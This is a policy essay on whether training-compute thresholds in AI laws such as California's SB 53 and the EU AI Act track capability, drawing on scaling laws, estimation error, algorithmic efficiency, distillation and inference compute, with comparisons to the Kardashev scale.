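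The alternative is to treat the original run as part of what the second company "used". This closes the gap, but it would also classify a hobbyist who spends an afternoon tuning a large open model as a frontier developer. The European fraction handles both cases sensibly, since the second company would be responsible for the model and the hobbyist would not. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition, so their laws presumably have the same ambiguity.

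The same wording affects other ways of deriving one model from another. The Center for Data Innovation lists several, including quantisation (storing the parameters in fewer bits), pruning (deleting some of them) and distillation (training a new model on the old one's answers). Quantisation and pruning alter an existing model, so under SB 53 the derived model keeps the original's compute count. Distillation produces a new model, so its count starts from zero, even when it can do most of what the old one could.

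## Whether a tenfold step in compute marks a step in capability

The two main legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, are only a tenth of a type apart at Sagan's spacing, and neither corresponds to a physical benchmark like the power output of a star or galaxy. For each tenfold increase in compute to mark a step in capability, the behaviour of AI models has to change identifiably from one step to the next.

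The legal thresholds don't mark any such step. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the current definitions, and the thresholds make more sense as a response to the models of 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of that year, took about 2.1 x 10^25 operations to train. The European threshold, at about half that figure, covered the best models of the day, while the American one, nearly five times as high as GPT-4's total, would first apply to a later generation.

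### Errors and the width of a tier

If an estimate of a civilisation's power use is wrong by a factor of three, its Kardashev rating changes by only 0.05. For an AI model estimated at 5 x 10^25 operations, the same error means the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 x 10^25 to 1.5 x 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the American threshold.

Errors of this size are common when developers don't publish their figures. Epoch AI estimates the compute of some models from their scores on benchmarks (standard tests). When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval that reached a factor of five. Its estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, was 1.5 x 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold, but the true figure of 7.9 x 10^24 is below it. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet,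 Epoch AI used the company's comments about cost to estimate a range of 1.1 x 10^25 to 1.0 x 10^26, which covers almost the whole distance between the two thresholds.

A model halfway between 10^25 and 10^26 on a logarithmic scale is only a factor of 3.2 from each, so thresholds this close together leave little room for error. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 gives figures for 25 models at or above 10^25, and a threefold error would move all but xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 x 10^26) to or across one of the two thresholds. A threefold error is too pessimistic for the nine estimates that Epoch AI rates as high-precision. Developers also know their own totals much better than outsiders do, so the uncertainty mainly affects regulators who want to check whether a developer has classified its model correctly.

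Much wider tiers would remove the problem, but they would group together systems that tiers are meant to separate. A tier with Sagan's spacing that started at 6 x 10^18 operations, the size of a small research experiment, would extend to 6 x 10^28 and put that experiment in the same class as the leading models of 2026.

### Scaling laws and the smooth fall in loss

The scaling laws for a model's loss are the best evidence that compute matters. A language model predicts text one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so better predictions lower the loss.

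The most widely used law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. To the results they fitted a formula now known by the name of their final model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model and dataset of unlimited size, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The constants published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

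A fixed compute budget C forces a trade-off between the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, because C is about 6 x N x D. Substituting C/(6N) for D leaves the loss as a function of N alone, and the best split is at the N that minimizes it. With the 2022 constants and a budget of 10^25 operations, the loss is lowest at about 117 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, where it is 1.69 + 0.07 + 0.09 = 1.85.

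These constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed, and that rounding one exponent had added further bias. The 2022 constants implied that a model the size of Chinchilla should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, but its developers had used 20, in line with their other two methods. The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37) also give about 20.

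| Training compute (FLOP) | Best loss, 2022 constants | Best loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 10^25 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The correction changes the advice to developers considerably, but not the shape of the curve. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above E with the 2022 constants, and about 34% with the corrected ones. The percentage is the same from 10^21 to 10^22 as from 10^25 to 10^26, so the curve has no bend or jump that would justify a legal threshold at one power of ten rather than another. The fall in loss between the two legal thresholds is also small in absolute terms, from 1.85 to 1.80. This raises the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct token from 15.7% to 16.5%.

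Both legal thresholds are also far above the range of the data. In the experiments that compared models at fixed budgets, the largest budget was 3 x 10^21 operations, less than 1/3,000 of the European threshold. The formula could fail at such large budgets, but it gives no reason to expect a natural boundary at either threshold.

### Sudden gains on particular tasks

A smooth fall in loss is compatible with a sharp rise in a particular skill. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain why, building on earlier work. Many tasks require a model to get a whole sequence of tokens right. If the part of the loss above E is L - E, and the answer has T tokens, the chance of getting every token right is roughly

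accuracy = e^(-(L - E) x T)

The table applies this to the 2022 Chinchilla constants for two answer lengths.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy, 5-token answer | Accuracy, 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 10^24 | 33% | 1% |
| 10^25 | 46% | 4% |
| 10^26 | 58% | 11% |
| 10^27 | 68% | 22% |

Someone who tested only the longer task would see almost no improvement up to 10^24 and then rapid improvement, although the loss had fallen by the same proportion at every step. The figures only illustrate the shape, because the formula treats tokens as independent and the average loss on general text is not the error rate on any real task. But they show that each task improves rapidly over its own range of compute. A hundred-token answer, for example, would still succeed less than once in a thousand attempts at 10^27. A lawmaker could look for the compute at which one dangerous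 skill starts to improve rapidly, but the answer would not apply to the next skill.

Even the size of a step in capability depends on how it is measured. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute under the 2022 exponents (the corrected ones give about 50), so a tenfold increase falls well short. They distinguish scores with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers, from measures without one, such as the length of task a model can finish. On a test with a ceiling, cheaper models eventually catch up with expensive ones because no model can score above 100%. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap can persist or grow. In their example, one software engineer checks an AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, while another wants to hand over the longest possible job. As models improve, extra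 compute will matter less and less to the first engineer but will keep making a noticeable difference to the second.

Not every task follows either kind of curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse with scale, or showed too much noise or too little trend to predict. Some of this irregularity probably comes from the tests. For example, two groups tested models on a set of common-sense questions but offered different numbers of answer choices, and only one group's models improved smoothly. Lourie and colleagues allow that better measurement may make some tasks easier to predict. For now, a good scaling law for loss is weak evidence about how any specific ability will change with scale.

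### How well compute predicts test results

Loss predicts ability much better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 paper, reports in its survey of earlier work that the relationship then holds across model sizes, architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens. Compute should therefore predict results well within one developer's family of models, which share data and methods, and less well across developers.

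Studies of single model families support this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) covers Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of software task (by the time it takes a human) that a model completes half the time. Most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. One common slope for 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, explained 91% of the variation within each group. The figure rose to 95% after adjustment for models that had split their compute inefficiently between parameters and data.

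Their estimate implies that ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A model that could manage one-hour tasks would then manage tasks of nearly three hours, a substantial gain. But the relationship is another smooth curve, and it is based on only two model families. The gains also seem to level off somewhat among the largest models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability index. Across three generations of Llama models, the index rose by an average of 0.39 for each tenfold increase in compute. For comparison, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.56. By their formula for converting the index into time horizons, a rise of 0.39 makes the horizon about four times as long. The Llama 3.1 models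 had a flatter slope of about 0.28, which makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, the same as Whitfill and colleagues found. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both estimates use Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope, which they could not explain.

Compute tracks capability much less closely across developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It excludes models that reason at length before answering. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Compute, developer and release period together explained 53% across the full set.

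On average, a tenfold increase in compute still helped a lot, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69% on a scale that corrects for guessing. But even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to get the same result. That 41-fold difference is about four times the tenfold gap between the two legal thresholds.

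The effect on tiers can be estimated roughly by assuming that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A 41-fold spread between those percentiles then corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude. If two models came from the same developer and period, and one had ten times the compute of the other, the smaller one would score higher about one time in eight. That chance would fall to about one in eighty with a hundredfold difference in compute and rise to nearly one in three with a threefold difference. Comparisons between developers would be less reliable, since some developers are consistently more efficient than others.

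A tenfold step may also add less capability at the highest levels of compute. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into two equal groups by compute, the estimated effect of a tenfold increase was less than half as large in the upper group. Poor data could explain part of the difference, because the compute figures for large proprietary models are often guesses, and errors in measuring compute make its effect look smaller. But Whitfill and colleagues saw the same levelling off in model families whose compute is well documented.

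Supporters of compute thresholds can point to a more favourable result in the same study. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but this share depends partly on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 (about 4 x 10^27) operations to train. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 x 10^25, which is about 60 times lower and falls below the American threshold instead of above it. Using the study's own slope, growth in compute would explain about 60% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 with Epoch AI's figure, and more than all of it with the higher figure. Compute remained the largest factor at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without models whose figures came from that outside source, so the ranking of causes looks safe even though the exact share is uncertain.

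Laws often set a threshold even where risk rises smoothly, as they do with the alcohol in a driver's blood. A blood alcohol limit works because a given level impairs most drivers to a broadly similar degree. Training compute is a less consistent guide to capability. A model trained with ten times more compute than another is usually, but not always, the more capable of the two. That is reliable enough for a threshold that only decides which models to examine, but a law that imposed heavier duties at every power of ten would regularly put the less capable of two models in the stricter tier.

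### How many models will cross each threshold

Regulators also need to know how many models each tier will contain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations by May 2025. A separate Epoch list from mid-2025 has 33 models from a dozen developers at or above 10^25. Of these, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. Clark predicted in 2024 that the European threshold would cover far more companies and systems than regulators expected.

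Epoch AI began its forecast by projecting the size of each year's largest training run from trends in investment, hardware and run length. It then used the historical pattern of smaller runs to estimate how many other models would come close to that size. Its conservative scenario assumes that spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion. The median scenario assumes that it reaches $200 billion by 2030, and the aggressive scenario assumes that it reaches $1 trillion.

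| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, 10^26 operations is the frontier in 2025 but about average for a notable model in 2030. Raising the threshold to 10^27 delays the first covered models by only about a year, and more than 100 models exceed it by 2030. These totals count each base model once, leaving out its fine-tuned versions, and omit models too obscure to enter the database. A law that counted every version separately would cover many more.

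Kumar and Manning (2025) used the same database in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and reached similar conclusions. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to increase every year.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold intended for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, which weakens the distinction between frontier models and the rest. The objection is fair if the law is meant to single out the most advanced models. If the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, a long list may mean that many models are that dangerous and the regulator needs more staff. The burden on companies also grows more slowly than the number of models, because one developer can release several models under the same safety framework.

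A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the class small. Kumar and Manning forecast that in each year from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 new models will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. But if training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, the threshold would rise tenfold about every 18 months, and models would drop out of the class without losing any abilities.

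## How better methods change what a fixed compute line means

A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability each year, because developers keep finding training methods that achieve more with the same amount of computation. The Kardashev scale has the same problem, since it ranks civilizations by energy use and better technology can do more with the same energy. Its critics pointed this out years before any law set a threshold in training operations.

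### Power without efficiency

Two civilisations that use the same power have the same Kardashev index, even if one gets a million times as much computing out of every joule. Ćirković and Robert Bradbury objected to this. As Gurses explains, they started from the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information, k x T x ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Dividing a civilisation's energy by that minimum gives the number of bits it could process, so a civilisation that computes in colder surroundings can do more with the same energy. Ćirković and Bradbury concluded that "we should either entirely abandon or significantly modify" Kardashev's classification.

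The objection is stronger against later uses of the scale than against Kardashev's own. He wanted to know whether a signal would arrive, and his formula used the same energy per bit for every transmitter, so efficiency could not vary. Anyone who uses the scale to rank civilisations by how advanced they are needs to account for efficiency.

The cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale that runs in the opposite direction to Kardashev's and ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. A Type I-minus civilisation builds and mines, working with objects of about its own size. Type II-minus manipulates genes, III-minus molecules, IV-minus atoms, V-minus atomic nuclei and VI-minus elementary particles. A Type Omega-minus civilisation manipulates the structure of space and time. Barrow focused on small scales because changing the world on a large scale "requires huge energy resources"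 and working on smaller scales had proved more economical. He thought humanity had only just entered Type IV-minus.

Gurses combines the two ideas in one index. It ranks a civilisation by the number of operations it could perform each second, where an operation sets one two-state element of matter, such as a logic gate, to a chosen value. With P for power in watts and e for the energy per operation in joules:

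operations per second = P / e

index = K + B, where B = log10(e0 / e) / 10

K is the Kardashev index and B measures efficiency. The reference energy e0 is 2.61 x 10^-23 joules, the least energy needed to erase a bit at 2.725 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills the universe. A modern logic gate uses about 1.5 x 10^-15 joules each time it switches, including the losses in generating and delivering the electricity. That gives humanity a B of -0.78. Adding this to a K of 0.73 gives a combined index of -0.05.

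Barrow's levels contribute little to B. Gurses finds that the minimum energy for resetting a random bit is the same whether a civilisation stores the bit in a large switch or in the spin of an electron. The gap between real devices and that minimum matters instead. Between the vacuum tubes of 1950 and current logic gates, the energy per logic operation fell by 11.7 orders of magnitude, more than one Kardashev type at Sagan's spacing, while humanity's K rose by only 0.08. By Gurses's accounting, about 94% of the growth in humanity's capacity to process information since 1950 came from efficiency, which Kardashev's scale does not measure.

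### The same sum for AI models

A threshold in operations already allows for more efficient chips but not for better training methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much capability a method gets out of each operation, relative to some reference method. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the logarithms add in the same way as K and B:

log10(effective compute) = log10(training compute) + log10(algorithmic efficiency)

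Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. After t years, the same capability takes 10^26 / 3^t FLOP. The required compute falls from the American threshold of 10^26 to the European threshold of 10^25 when 3^t equals 10, after about 2.1 years. If the law had copied Sagan's spacing of the Kardashev scale and put its thresholds ten orders of magnitude apart, the fall from one threshold to the next would take about 21 years.

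As methods improve, a developer who trains a model with just under 10^26 operations every year gets the equivalent of 3 x 10^26 after one year and 9 x 10^26 after two, yet the law treats all three models alike. The largest training runs also keep growing, so models above the threshold become ordinary. A fixed line can therefore become too broad and too narrow at once. The Center for Data Innovation describes how developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk face unnecessary compliance costs, while risky systems stay outside a law written for them.

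Neither training compute nor efficiency dominates the growth of effective compute in AI, unlike in the history of humanity's computing. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, better methods account for about 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

### How fast methods improve

The tripling in the example is a reasonable round number, but estimates vary widely. The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is about a 2.7-fold improvement a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a tenfold saving takes 15 months at the low end and four years at the high end.

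In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced these gains. They trained small models and removed one improvement at a time, such as a better optimiser or a newer way of encoding word order. Together, the improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's group had estimated for the whole period.

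Most of the difference seems to come from improvements whose value grows with the size of the training run. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth as much compute as its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these scaling curves to the compute budgets of 2023, added other gains from experiments, theory and the literature, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and the better split between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues worked out. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since none of the transformers in the scaling experiments had more than about 29 million parameters. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement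 learning.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower figure of about 1.6-fold a year for progress with training data and model size held fixed.

Ho and colleagues, who measure capability on a single index, describe their estimates of how fast methods improve as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A rough calculation from their figures shows how much the result depends on the index gain expected from added compute. The best models gained 0.55 on the index each year. If ten times the compute adds 0.39, the average across three generations of Llama models, a year's progress was equivalent to using 26 times the compute. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 6 for better methods. If the calculation instead uses the smaller gain seen in the Llama 3.1 models, that factor rises to 23.

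The highest estimate comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. The post estimates how quickly later developers cut the compute needed to match an existing model. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the commenter expected a figure close to earlier estimates.

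| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 4.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x | 3.1 years |
| Ho and others (2024), 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x | 2.3 years |
| Catching up with an existing model | 60x | 7 months |

The commenter is probably right that 60-fold overstates how fast the best methods improve. But the speed of catching up may matter more for a legal threshold, because a regulator wants to know how soon after a dangerous capability first appears somebody can reproduce it with compute below the line. If the first model with that capability used far more compute than necessary, this could happen within months.

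Similar estimates may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Two measure training efficiency, and the other measures the cost of running a finished model, which has fallen largely because developers keep distilling their best models into small ones.

Some evidence also suggests that progress has recently sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after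 that, roughly seven times as fast.

Larger training runs could explain part of this, since more compute also lowers the loss. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation than a lasting acceleration. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, along with a backlog of unused computing power. This is plausible, though gw does not claim to know that it is true. Either way, a law that assumed steady progress would have been too strict for a while and then suddenly too lax.

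### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, these models include some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

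If so, several leading models of 2026 are not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which therefore require no transparency report for them. McCandlish similarly concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. According to IT之家, he cited an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which he said had escaped regulation because the rules relied only on that threshold. The European threshold of 10^25 would still cover any of the models that used more than a tenth of the compute in the American threshold.

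Anthropic has a stake in the argument, because it wants Congress to adopt a 10^25 threshold and benefits from a reputation for efficiency. But the disclosure also has disadvantages for the company. Laboratories usually keep these figures from competitors, and McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently. He acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see the others' figures, so the comparison is a guess.

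McCandlish gave no model names or individual totals. A follow-up post made clear that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that some of the Opus models, a tier below, used less. He had earlier estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 x 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, but lowered that estimate after the announcement. The number format of the operations is also unclear, as is whether the totals include synthetic data generated by larger models.

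According to backslashN, better methods are bad news for international agreements that would slow AI development by monitoring large computing clusters. Such an agreement can allow developers to publish better methods only if nobody outside the monitored clusters has enough compute to use them. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 x 10^26 operations and methods developed since then have cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a rival would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match its successors. Another threefold improvement would lower the requirement to about 3 x 10^25, so on these guesses the monitors would have some more time, but Nesov's reply doesn't settle whether such agreements can work.

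### Distillation as a second route below a line

Better methods let a developer train a capable model from scratch with less compute. Distillation also reduces the compute needed, by copying from an existing model. The developer has a strong model, the teacher, generate answers to many questions, then trains a smaller model, the student, on those answers. A developer who owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text. The student doesn't have to learn the same things from raw data, so it needs much less training to reach a given level of capability.

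Suppose the teacher has 500 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. The student has 30 billion active parameters and learns from 3 trillion tokens that the teacher generates.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 x 5 x 10^11 x 50 x 10^12 | 1.5 x 10^26 |
| Writing the student's data | 2 x 5 x 10^11 x 3 x 10^12 | 3.0 x 10^24 |
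| Training the student | 6 x 3 x 10^10 x 3 x 10^12 | 5.4 x 10^23 |

Even under the broad European rule, which counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, the student's total is 3.5 x 10^24, about a third of the European threshold and less than a fortieth of the teacher's compute. The law would cover the student only if it also counted the teacher's training or expressly included distilled models, as New York's bill did at first.

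In one respect, distillation threatens a compute line less than better methods do, because it needs a teacher model. If the teacher was above the line, its developer has already had to report on it, which gives a regulator some warning of what its students may be able to do. Better methods can produce a new capability below the line without any such warning. But the warning is of limited use when the student belongs to another company or country. The regulator and the teacher's developer may not even know that the student exists.

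The two routes are also hard for outsiders to tell apart. Nesov speculates that one of the recent Opus models may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If Anthropic distilled several of its models this way, their low compute totals would be due partly to the compute spent on Mythos and partly to better algorithms, and a rival without a similar model could not repeat the result with as little compute.

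### Two replies in defence of the line

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that legislatures are free to change them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, recommended mechanisms for updating threshold values and, if necessary, replacing the metric. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold without a new law, whereas California's yearly review cannot. The Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for an amendment.

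Moving the line requires an estimate of how fast methods improve. The American threshold of 10^26 dates from October 2023, a little over three years ago. If algorithmic efficiency has grown 1.6-fold a year since then, a threshold marking the same capability would now be about 2.3 x 10^25. At 2.1-fold a year it would be about 10^25, the figure Anthropic proposes, and at 3-fold a year about 3 x 10^24. The European threshold is therefore too low or too high by this standard, depending on which estimate is right.

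A threshold that keeps falling also loses one of its main advantages, which is that it automatically exempts small developers. At Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 3 x 10^24 operations costs about $2 million, which many startups and some universities can afford. Lawmakers could protect them with a revenue or spending test, as some of the American rules do, but whether a developer is covered would then depend less on the number of operations.

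Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to cover a constant level of danger needs a falling threshold, while one meant to cover only the few largest models needs a rising one. With efficiency growing threefold a year and training compute 4.6-fold, the two thresholds would move apart by a factor of about 14 every year. Being able to revise the threshold does not help much until the legislature has chosen between these purposes.

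Another reply is that better methods help whoever has the most compute. If every developer gets the same threefold improvement, one with ten times the compute of another still has ten times the effective compute, and new capabilities still appear first in the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms improved efficiency only about 20-fold for someone training with 10^16 operations, but more than 3,000-fold at the scale of the notable models of 2023. This strengthens the reply, because large developers would then gain more from new methods than small ones.

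This is a good argument for using compute to decide where to look first. But it assumes that developers have access to similar methods, which is doubtful when laboratories keep their best ideas secret. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency within single developers and periods, which is larger than the difference in compute between most leading models. McCandlish's statement suggests that a company can reach the frontier without the largest runs. The argument also concerns how models rank against each other, whereas a dangerous level of skill in designing pathogens remains dangerous even when a hundred companies have models with that skill and another model is far ahead.

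### Effective compute as a legal unit

Because a fixed number of operations yields more capability as methods improve, a statute could instead set its threshold in effective compute, following Gurses's repair of the Kardashev scale. A line at 10^26 effective operations would, in principle, mark the same capability in 2030 as in 2023, but the efficiency term is difficult to measure.

Gurses can measure B against a physical reference. The minimum energy for erasing a bit follows from the laws of thermodynamics, and every civilisation at rest relative to the background radiation measures the same temperature for that radiation. The index still depends on choices, such as how much of the circuit to include when calculating the energy of one switching event. Depending on that choice, published figures range from 3.2 x 10^-17 to about 3 x 10^-15 joules, which changes humanity's B by 0.2. In AI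 law, an equivalent change would move a threshold from 10^25 to 10^27.

Algorithmic efficiency has no physical reference point. Nobody knows the least computation that could produce a given capability, so researchers compare one training method with another. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as f(C), where a developer using the new method with C / f(C) operations gets the same performance as one using the old method with C operations. The value of f depends on the old method chosen for comparison, the scale of training and the test of performance.

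Whether a measurement shows any algorithmic progress can depend on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The algorithmic efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. A legislature could write a reference method into the statute, but any method it chose would soon be obsolete, and regulators would be comparing new models with designs that nobody had trained at full scale.

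A more practical problem is that a method's benefit can depend on the scale of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. Suppose a developer uses this method to train a model with 5 x 10^25 operations. Its effective compute is 5.5 x 10^25 by the small-scale factor, which is below a line of 10^26, and 2 x 10^26 by the large-scale factor, which is above it. Finding out which is right would require training a model of the older design until it performed equally well. That would take 2 x 10^26 operations, four times as many as the model under review, and cost about $140 million at Clark's prices.

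Davidson thinks the effect is small in AI companies' own measurements, because the companies probably compare each new method with one from a few months earlier. A regulator could chain such comparisons together if each covered the whole training recipe. Multiplying the gains from separate improvements gives the wrong total. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it predicted a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. The comparisons would also have to come from the developers, who would face heavier duties if their methods were more efficient and who regard those methods as trade secrets. Compute appeals to lawmakers largely because outsiders can check it against invoices and logs, which they could not do with effective compute.

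The choice of test matters just as much. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), so it leaves out any capability gained that way. Anthropic's figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show how large the omission can be. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. The test set-ups differed, so small gaps between scores may mean little, but a regulator who calculated efficiency from loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

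A regulator could instead calculate effective compute from a broad index of capability, but trustworthy scores on that index would already be more informative than the effective compute calculated from them. Effective compute is still useful before training, when there is nothing to test yet and a developer has to predict whether its next model will be covered. An approximate efficiency factor that the regulator publishes and revises every year would probably be enough for this. It would be an administrative convention, like the price indexes governments use to adjust tax thresholds for inflation even though economists disagree about the right basket of goods.

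## Computation used after training

Effective compute and plain training compute both exclude computation used after training. A legal threshold on either measure rests on the assumption that this later computation makes little difference to what a model can do. That was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, which mostly answered straight away. Since then, developers have found several ways to make models more capable by using more compute at inference.

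### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams of agents

A language model uses about the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so the simplest way to increase the computation is to let it write more. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, so it can break up a problem, correct a mistake and start again. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it uses about a hundred times as much computation as it would if it answered directly.

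A user can also run the model many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 - (1 - p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is 63% with 1,000 attempts and 99% with 5,000. Real attempts share the model's weaknesses, so they are not fully independent and the gain is smaller. The user also needs a way to recognise the right answer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a proof or run a program. There is no such test for a business plan, so extra attempts soon stop helping.

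Teams of agents combine the two methods. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Several agents can split up a problem, try different approaches and share what they find.

None of this computation adds to the training total unless the developer then trains the model on the results. SB 53 classifies a model the same way whether one copy answers a single question or ten thousand copies work on a problem for a week.

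### How much training compute inference can save

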